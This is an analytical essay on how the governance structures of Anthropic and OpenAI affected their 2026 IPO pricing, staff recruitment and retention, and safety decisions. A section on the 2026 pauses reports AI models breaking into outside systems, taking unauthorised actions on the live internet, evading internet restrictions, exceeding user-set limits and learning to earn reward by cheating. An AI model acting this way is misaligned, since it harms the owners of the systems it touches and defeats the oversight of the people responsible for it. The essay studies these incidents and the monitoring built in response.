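Anthropic's listing was the largest test of whether investors would buy into a lab with unusual terms. On 10 November 2026 the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. It then increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and sold them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, The Tech Portal reports. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The public offering was the largest on record. It succeeded while many investors were worried about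 an AI bubble, as Katz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

Investors wanted six to seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO*. Their orders reportedly totaled nearly $500 billion, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. On the first day of trading, the shares rose by as much as 34% and closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price. The main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

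This demand shows that public investors were willing to own a company with a Trust, but not what they would have paid for the shares without one, because nobody offered them that alternative. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue. The table shows what that price would imply under different assumptions about how investors valued the Trust.

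| Assumed effect of the Trust on the price | Value of Anthropic without the Trust | Cost of the Trust to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% premium | $1.43 trillion | A gain of $71 billion |
| None | $1.5 trillion | Nothing |
| 5% discount | $1.58 trillion | $79 billion |
| 20% discount | $1.88 trillion | $375 billion |

Strong demand for the shares is consistent with every row. Banks set an offer price low enough to attract plenty of buyers, so an offering can be heavily oversubscribed at a discounted price. Large investors also tend to ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. The number of orders therefore measures how attractive the shares were at roughly $83. A discount for the Trust would have made them more attractive to investors who did not mind the Trust.

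The first-day rise has the same limitation. Buyers on the exchange valued the 980 million shares at about $14 billion more than Anthropic and the selling shareholders had charged for them, but they too were buying shares in a company with the Trust.

Earlier valuations are also weak evidence of how investors viewed the governance terms. Investors had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in early October, just after the first reports of the founders' voting share, and the final figure was a quarter lower. Doubts about AI spending grew over the same weeks, so the governance terms may not explain the drop. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, which could easily have worried investors more than its trust did.

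Analysts paid more attention to the business than to governance. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) gave the company's governance 8 out of 10 in June, before the prospectus was public. He warned that this could fall to 5.5, depending partly on what happened to the Trust and whether the founders took control. Governance made up a fifth of his overall score, so the worst case would have lowered that score only from 8.2 to 7.7. By contrast, he calculated that gross margins below 35% would cut the company's fair value by at least 70%.

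Rolfes varied margins and revenue in his valuation scenarios, but not governance. That could mean the Trust mattered little to the price, or that he had no good way to quantify its effect. Axios, by contrast, had called PBC status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. That seems legally wrong, since the foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, while a PBC's shareholders can normally appoint their own.

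A cleaner test would be a change in the Trust's power while the shares were trading. If Anthropic announced that it was abolishing the Trust, and no other news came out that day, the change in the share price would roughly show how much investors thought the Trust cost them. Anthropic made its latest changes to the Trust before the listing, when its shares had no public market price.

### Founder control at SpaceX

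Investors accept shares with weak voting rights at companies that make no claim to protect the public from AI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and its banks then sold additional shares, bringing the total to $85.7 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, and the shares opened 11% higher. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the listing concentrated power in Musk, whereas Anthropic's founders share theirs.

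Many of the people who bought Anthropic's shares were therefore used to owning part of a company they could not control. They might have accepted the founders' 50.1% of the vote, as they had accepted Musk's power, because they wanted to own part of a fast-growing company and founder control came with it. If so, their acceptance does not show that they sympathized with Anthropic's mission.

But SpaceX's success better explains why investors would accept the Class F share than why they would accept the Class T share. A founder with a large shareholding loses money when the share price falls, so outside investors can expect him to care about it. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares and have a duty to the mission. An investor who is comfortable with Musk's control might reasonably worry more about a trustee who could support a two-year delay without losing money.

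The founders' power may have made the Trust more acceptable to investors who feared the trustees. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, but electing one of them requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control, and the founders and employees together could override the Trust.

### Why investors accepted Anthropic's terms

Some investors may have thought the terms made Anthropic more valuable. Chen and Mezzanotti's results suggest that a minority of funds pay attention to a company's social purpose. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that capability and safety were "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. A bank or hospital might well prefer to buy AI from a company with a reputation for caution. But an investor can value that reputation without valuing a trust that could dismiss the chief executive. No investor appears to have said publicly that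 it paid more because of the Trust.

Other investors may have expected the terms never to constrain the company. Anthropic had spent years reassuring investors that its trustees would not cause a crisis like OpenAI's, and the trustees had never publicly opposed its leaders. The prospectus did warn that some decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", but lawyers include such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and investors read many of them. An investor who expected a 2% chance of a serious clash, and a loss of half the company's value if one occurred, would pay only 1% less for the shares.

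The most plausible explanation is that most investors tolerated the terms because they expected them to cost very little. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where commercial investors accepted a cap on returns when it seemed out of reach and refused it when it was not. It also fits the analysts' focus on margins and computing costs. Amazon and Google could also influence Anthropic as its suppliers.

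This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic needed safety-minded investors in 2021, when it had no product to sell. By the time Google and later venture firms invested, the company's documents already provided for outsiders to choose directors. Investors often accept an existing arrangement that they would have resisted if founders had proposed it during negotiations. Tallinn and the other early investors may therefore have made the Trust easier to establish, even if they never asked for it. But the founders were in such demand that they might have found commercial backers on the same terms.

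Investors' tolerance will be easier to judge if the Trust's directors ever block a profitable product. A small fall in the share price would suggest that investors had allowed for such decisions when they bought. A 20% fall, or about $300 billion at the listing valuation, would suggest that they had not, unless the danger that alarmed the directors had also frightened investors.

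## Whether the terms helped the labs recruit and keep staff

Employees may have cared about these terms more than investors did. Only a small group of researchers can build the most advanced models, and they can work almost anywhere. Those who fear AI might prefer a lab whose structure is meant to restrain it, or accept less pay to work there. OpenAI's early history supports this fairly well. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because recruits may have joined for its safety mission, admired colleagues or fast-rising shares rather than its Trust. DeepMind's ethics board probably attracted few people, since Google and DeepMind kept its powers and members secret.

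### What OpenAI offered its first researchers

OpenAI's founders expected the nonprofit to help them hire. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman planned for researchers' employment contracts to mention the board's power to block dangerous releases. Musk thought the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, he admitted that rivals would pay more, "but we believe the goal and the structure are right".

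On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone there. He told Musk that the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he still wanted to pay them more. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers.

Two months later, Greg Brockman listed what OpenAI was competing against.

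| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms, per year |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 | $275,000 and Y Combinator stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, offered verbally | $275,000 and Y Combinator stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 and $600,000 in stock at Google | $275,000 and Y Combinator stock |
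| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000 |

Schulman gave up little or no pay, at least after the raise. Tulloch would have taken a pay cut of more than 60%, and Brockman described him as very close to accepting but worried about the money. Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house. Brockman also thought OpenAI might have lost an intern over pay, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher."

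Some recruits did turn down more money to work at OpenAI, which was then a charity. Zaremba told Wired in 2016 that other companies had offered him two or three times his market value, and that these offers put him off. The Verge Today (2024) reported that Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million at OpenAI in 2016, but he said he had refused several times that amount.

It is less clear that they joined for the restraint. The Wired article *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free* describes OpenAI's main attraction as the chance to do research without worrying about products or quarterly earnings, and to share most of it. Sutskever wrote privately in January 2016 that OpenAI might eventually stop sharing its science, but that openness was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". He was replying to a critic who thought giving away AI research could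 make the world less safe. A researcher who joined to publish freely was attracted by the nonprofit form, but not necessarily by its protection against catastrophe.

Feldman and colleagues note that by 2019 OpenAI said it needed its capped-profit company to attract talent as well as investment. Unlike the charity, the company could give employees a stake in OpenAI's success.

### Experiments on social responsibility and pay

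The early hires' accounts can't show what the same people would have demanded from a lab without a mission. Researchers can test this with an experiment in which they tell only some workers about an employer's good works. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, did this on two websites for short-term jobs and recorded the pay workers would accept. The workers didn't know they were in a study.

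On Elance, freelancers bid for work from a real start-up, and those who had learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less on average. The other site was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where tasks usually take a few minutes and rarely pay more than a dollar. There the message came from a fictitious company and lowered the average worker's pay demands only slightly. But the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have wanted, which is encouraging for a lab that wants to hire only the best.

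The amounts at stake on Elance were tiny compared with a researcher's salary. Jobs there were typically worth hundreds of dollars, and a 44% discount on a $300 job costs the freelancer $132. Tulloch was considering a loss of about $500,000 a year. A freelancer can also take one low-paid job to see what the employer is like, but a researcher who leaves a senior post may not get it back.

The reason for the discount may not apply to AI labs either. A survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggested that they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. An anonymous freelancer has few other ways to judge that, but a well-known researcher can ask former colleagues. Both employers were also profit-seeking businesses, and Burbano compared a message with no message, so the experiments didn't test whether a binding promise works better than an unenforceable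 one. They support the idea that a stated mission can lower wage demands, but not that a trust or a charity's control would lower them further.

Burbano also cites research on scientists, which is closer to the labs' situation. It found that scientists accept lower pay in return for being allowed to do and publish science, and that better qualified scientists give up more pay. Zaremba's choice in 2015 looks much like this.

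### The former employees' brief

The most direct evidence about legal structure comes from twelve people who worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. In April 2025 they submitted a court brief supporting Musk's attempt to keep the nonprofit in control. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), they said that executives had repeatedly stressed the structure's importance, that the structure had helped with recruitment, and that the nonprofit's mission had inspired many people to join.

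They also said that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Anthropic also claimed to put safety first, so anyone who chose OpenAI over Anthropic because of the nonprofit was comparing the two labs' structures as well as their missions. Press reports of the brief do not say how many recruits turned down other labs for this reason.

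One signatory, Todor Markov, thought the promise had helped attract recruits without restraining the company. In a declaration filed with the brief, he called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Markov had since joined Anthropic, a rival, but still had much of his savings in OpenAI shares. He might have lost a lot of money if Musk had won. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would not change.

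The signatories described their motives years later, in the middle of a dispute. Most of them had worked on safety or policy, so their account does not show what motivated OpenAI's engineers or salespeople. The judge declined to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her, so no court tested its claims. Even so, the signatories had little reason to lie about having chosen OpenAI partly for its structure, and their account fits what the founders wrote in 2015.

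### Who stays and who moves

Anthropic keeps its staff unusually well, but the labs' ranking on retention does not match the strength of their governance terms. The table combines figures from two firms. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted how many new employees stayed through their second year. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies and compared arrivals with departures.

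| Lab | Owner or guardian | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| DeepMind | Alphabet | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | Public shareholders and its founder | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |

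Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) gives the retention figures. DeepMind had lost its bid for independence years earlier, yet its retention rate was within two points of Anthropic's. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, had a much lower rate. Its figure probably covers staff who were there during the crisis of November 2023, so it may reflect the damage from a fight over governance more than the appeal of nonprofit control.

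SignalFire's figures also cover only people hired by about the spring of 2023. Anthropic was then two years old, so the group cannot have been very large, and its members joined before the Trust had elected any directors. SignalFire invests in start-ups and uses its database to help them recruit, so it has an interest in publicising its data. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives no retention rates for individual labs, so it does not show whether Anthropic has kept its lead on this measure.

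Zeki's more dramatic ratios depend heavily on how fast each lab is growing. A lab that grows by a share g in a year and loses a share q of its original staff must have hired g + q, so its ratio of arrivals to departures is (g + q)/q. If every lab lost 10% of its staff a year, the growth rates in the table would give Anthropic a ratio of 16, OpenAI 11 and DeepMind 4. The actual ratios suggest that Anthropic lost people more slowly than the others, but that much of its lead over DeepMind comes from growth. This check is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. Zeki also relies on public information, so it may miss people who don't disclose where they work.

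Movement between the labs favours Anthropic too. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, by August 2026, a quarter of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year had gone to Anthropic. But 21% had gone to Meta, which promised no such restraint, and only 14% to OpenAI. If researchers had been choosing mainly by structure, Meta should not have attracted more of them than OpenAI.

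The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A former engineer added that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's researchers suspect that stricter rules on publishing also drove people away. None of these reasons concerns the lapsed ethics board, although Turner resigned the same year over the Pentagon contract.

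Colleagues also matter to recruitment, and their influence is hard to separate from that of a lab's mission. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. If a lab's structure persuades one admired scientist to join, several more may follow who know little about that structure, but a very large pay offer to the first scientist could have the same effect.

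Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic would not match Meta's enormous offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he added that employees were staying anyway. They may have stayed for the mission, but they also held shares that were rising fast in value, so refusing Meta was not necessarily a financial sacrifice. After Anthropic's listing, once employees can sell their shares freely, they will no longer have to stay to wait for a payout, and a high retention rate would be better evidence that they value the company's mission or governance.

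### Staff loyalty in 2023 and the departures of 2024

In November 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the nonprofit's board resigned, even though the board's control had supposedly attracted them. One explanation is that most of them joined after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017, and Sutskever planned for 120 by January 2019, two months before that change. If it kept to that plan, at least 650 of its 770 employees in 2023 had joined when equity was already part of the offer.

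In June 2015 Altman suggested avoiding this conflict by giving researchers shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. The 2019 structure instead tied employees' wealth to OpenAI, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back.

The letter shows that people attracted by a lab's governance structure will not necessarily support that structure when the directors use their power. The staff could still have valued nonprofit control in principle and thought that these directors were using it badly.

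Safety researchers began leaving in larger numbers the following year. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, left in May 2024. Feldman and colleagues report that Leike's departure was attributed to growing concern about the company's commitment to safety. Murati and two other executives left in September, which insiders linked to the move towards a for-profit structure. By then, nine of the eleven founders had stepped down or taken a long leave.

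Leike and Sutskever left while the nonprofit still had full legal control, and the plan to remove that control did not become known until September. The nonprofit's legal control was therefore not enough to keep people who had lost confidence in the company's conduct. When OpenAI later announced its plan, Leike wrote that it was "not what I signed up for".

Equity helped OpenAI recruit people, but it also gave the company a way to keep them quiet after they left. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it if they wanted to keep the equity they had earned. The Decoder reports that Altman at first denied knowing about this, but that documents with his signature later came out.

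Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that OpenAI was more likely than other technology companies to face protests from its staff because it began as a nonprofit devoted to building AGI safely. A company that recruits people by promising restraint will employ more people who object when it breaks the promise, which is inconvenient for its managers but may benefit everyone else.

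### Whether hiring worried researchers makes a lab safer

Staff who worry about AI can design tests that others would skip, refuse to work on something dangerous, and tell directors or the public what executives leave out. OpenAI's board depended on such disclosures in 2023, when Sutskever and Murati supplied much of its evidence. If someone is going to build these systems anyway, it seems better that the people building them understand the danger.

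The same people also make the systems more powerful. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a critic of its leadership, and the researchers OpenAI recruited in 2015 helped turn a new charity into a serious rival to DeepMind. The nonprofit's promises added to the race between labs if these researchers would otherwise have stayed in universities, rather than working for Google.

Lower pay makes this subsidy larger. A researcher who gives up $500,000 a year to join a lab for its mission is in effect donating that money, which the lab can spend on computers. Ten such researchers would have contributed $5 million a year to OpenAI, half of Open Philanthropy's annual instalment, and unlike Open Philanthropy they would not have asked for a board seat.

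In return they got some influence, but it depended on their staying, acting together and being hard to replace. Individual resignations did OpenAI little harm. A week after Murati announced that she was leaving, the company completed a funding round that valued it at $157 billion. The employees' threat to quit in 2023 worked because nearly everyone joined in, and safety researchers alone could not have done the same.

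Their influence also tends to shrink as a lab grows. SignalFire found in 2026 that the leading labs' sales, marketing and design staff looked much like those of large technology companies, and people in those jobs have less reason to choose an employer for its views on catastrophic risk. The most worried employees are also likely to leave first when a lab weakens its promises, so those who remain are less likely to resist the next change. Some who leave join a competitor or found one, as Sutskever did with Safe Superintelligence.

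The nonprofit's appeal to researchers probably did more to make OpenAI a capable lab than to restrain it. OpenAI's safety-minded employees produced valuable research and warnings, but had no formal power to act on them. Anthropic's employees have a little more formal power, because the founders would need the employees' Class E votes to overrule the Trust.

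## Whether the terms changed decisions about safety

Worried employees can persuade or resign, but the guardians of a lab's mission also have legal powers. The guardians are the bodies that hold the powers granted by protective terms: OpenAI's nonprofit board, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's Trust. There is very little public evidence that they have used those powers on questions of safety. The table covers decisions since 2022 that either disadvantaged a lab or exposed other people to risk.

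| Decision | Who visibly decided | Guardian | Guardian's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Management | Nonprofit board | Not told beforehand, according to former directors |
| OpenAI promises computing power for alignment research, July 2023 | Management | Nonprofit board | No visible part |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Board, on management's proposal | Trust | Advised |
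| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Chief executive | Trust | No visible part |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training, summer 2026 | Management | Trust | No visible part |
| OpenAI pauses some internal work and training, August and September 2026 | Management | Committee | Oversight, with no known intervention |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Management | Committee | Oversight, with no known intervention |
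| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Management | Committee | No visible part |

No guardian is publicly known to have made any of these decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit board did overrule management when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but it was not trying to stop a particular model. The public record is incomplete because guardians mostly meet in private. Fortune (2025) quotes Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

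### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Sutskever and Leike to work on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over the next four years.

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. The computing power used to train leading models was multiplying by about 4.2 each year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, it would be about 311 times larger by 2027, and the promised amount would be about 0.06% of it.

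OpenAI does not seem to have kept even this promise. People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never received the promised share. When Leike resigned that May, he said his team had struggled to get computing power. He also said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME reported. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had more to do.

Sutskever sat on the nonprofit's board when OpenAI made the promise, but four months later most of that board had left. There is no public sign that the new board asked management to account for the missing computing power. A funder could have made the promise enforceable by writing it into a grant agreement, but by 2023 OpenAI was taking billions from Microsoft and had little need for grants.

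### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

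The pledge had always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding.

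In the February 2026 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge before any competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

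Holden Karnofsky, who had held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee. This makes it hard to describe the change as investors prevailing over people who worry about AI.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two narrower promises to delay, which apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise would apply if a competitor close behind Anthropic had such a model and could not make that argument. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

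Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing protections.

Their main worry is still reasonable. If Anthropic had broken an explicit pledge, the public and perhaps regulators would have noticed. Now it can publish a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway, which is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. Even if Anthropic would never have paused, dropping the pledge made it easier to continue.

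The board had to consult the Trust before approving the rewrite, but neither has published what the trustees advised. In February 2026 the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so they could not have outvoted the other directors. If the trustees thought the change was a mistake, they had lost their best means of stopping it by being slow to fill board seats.

### The Trust's role under the new policy

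The trustees ordinarily hear about a decision after managers have made it. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send their decision and the report to the board and the Trust.

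The trustees have a veto in one important case. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own are putting the world at high risk, it may still want to release a new model because competitors' models would create most of that risk anyway. When this comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees can therefore block approval without first replacing any directors.

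Managers may be able to avoid the veto, because they write the report and could argue that the risk is low in absolute terms. The board can also rewrite the policy after merely consulting the trustees, so the veto is much less secure than the Trust's power to elect directors, which is in Anthropic's charter.

The Trust gained more powers on 29 April 2026, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's log of changes. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family member, partner or housemate who works there, and the same rule at OpenAI would have excluded Karnofsky as a reviewer in 2017.

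An outside review could supply the technical knowledge that the current trustees lack. The change came fifteen days after the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board, so the trustees may have used their new position to ask for it. Anthropic has not said who proposed it.

In July Anthropic also limited who could read the full Risk Reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance could. Now the company promises to share them with at least 200 employees, less than 4% of its staff of about 5,300, and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The change had a plausible security reason, but it reduced the number of people who could warn the trustees that a report was misleading.

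### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest case of a lab giving up business on principle came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

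Two months later, Google signed a contract allowing all lawful use, despite its old promise to Hassabis. The Trust is a weak explanation for why Anthropic refused and Google did not. Amodei led the refusal himself, and the trustees had no visible part in it. An ordinary company's board could have defended the same decision as good for the company's reputation.

The terms may still have helped Anthropic's chief executive. Amazon and Google, two of the company's largest investors, had no votes they could use to press for a compromise, and the Trust's directors did not need to keep investors happy. If the Trust quietly supported him against commercial pressure, that would leave as little trace as if it had done nothing. But even if it did protect a cautious founder in this way, that would not show it could restrain a reckless one.

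### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after their models broke into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems because of a mistake in setting up a test. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards in all these tests.

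Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cyber tests, according to OODA Loop. For several weeks it also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies blamed such environments for part of the problem, since a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating or causing harm. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it tests models. By the end of August it had resumed most of the training.

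OpenAI did much the same. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. Later that month it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also built a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the work if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built a similar system.

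Very different bodies oversee these two labs, but the labs responded to similar accidents in similar ways. The simplest explanation is that a company whose software attacks strangers faces lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, and would want to fix its testing environments whoever elected its directors. The pauses were also short and mostly did not affect products already on sale. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% over the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz.

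The release of Astra was a harder test for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, and the company released it on 3 September with stronger protections against misuse, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Goryachev, who analysed OpenAI's rules on his website, explains that OpenAI's leadership makes such decisions with oversight from the committee. The committee evidently let the release go ahead. It may have insisted on some of the protections, which would be a real effect, but nobody has said that it did.

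The decision the committee is most likely to have influenced is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. OpenAI gave up a planned October release because the model reportedly did not reliably stay within the limits users had set. But two months after the Hugging Face attack, an ordinary company would also have hesitated to sell a model known to exceed its instructions. Without the committee's minutes, it is impossible to tell whether the committee or commercial caution mattered more.

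On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, Hindustan Times reports. Taken literally, this is at least as strong as the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. But Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone, though it will admit outside evaluators. He adds that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research. Amodei's promise is not in the charter or the policy, and the Trust has no specific power to enforce it.

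### Labs without a guardian

Google DeepMind has no oversight body independent of Google, but its safety framework is much like Anthropic's, with capability levels at which it should add protections. The chief executives of both labs have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. The Trust has not led Anthropic to a visibly different position on pausing, the most expensive safety question a lab could face.

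Safety frameworks are also easy to copy. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted one after Anthropic, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. If Anthropic's terms made its first policy stronger, some of the benefit spread to labs that never accepted such terms. California can now fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

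Meta has no trust or nonprofit above it, and Mark Zuckerberg controls it through his shares. In September 2026 he said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. A lab can therefore hold back a model without such a body above it, at least when a founder wants to or the risk could embarrass the company.

xAI's record is worse. In 2025 it missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, and that summer it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading labs normally publish. Around the start of 2026 Grok produced sexualised images of real people, and regulators in several countries investigated. Musk had dropped the company's benefit corporation status well before then. He has warned about AI for at least as long as Amodei has, so a founder's stated fear of the technology is evidently not enough to make a lab act safely.

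### What the safety ratings measure

Independent ratings generally place Anthropic first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of labs' written policies, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

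| Area | Best score any company achieved on each criterion, combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. This is the simple average of the four figures in the second column, so each area seems to count for a quarter of the total. If one lab scored 75% on governance and another scored 20%, and both scored 20% in the other three areas, their totals would be about 34% and 20%, even though they planned to treat dangerous models in the same way.

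The overall score includes governance criteria, so using it as evidence that governance terms improve safety is circular. The circularity is only partial, because some of those criteria, such as audits and a senior risk officer, are measures any company could adopt without a trust. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while the median company scored zero. But the criteria also include board oversight, so a fair comparison would leave out the whole governance area.

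The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has the same difficulty. It grades labs on a wider set of practices in six areas, including governance and accountability. Both of its 2025 editions put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and DeepMind third, with xAI and Meta well behind.

Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written promises rather than their actions, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%. They found that most companies reserve discretion over the most important actions, for example by saying they "may consider" a pause. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic moved further toward measuring risk this way in 2026.

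### Separating the terms from the founders

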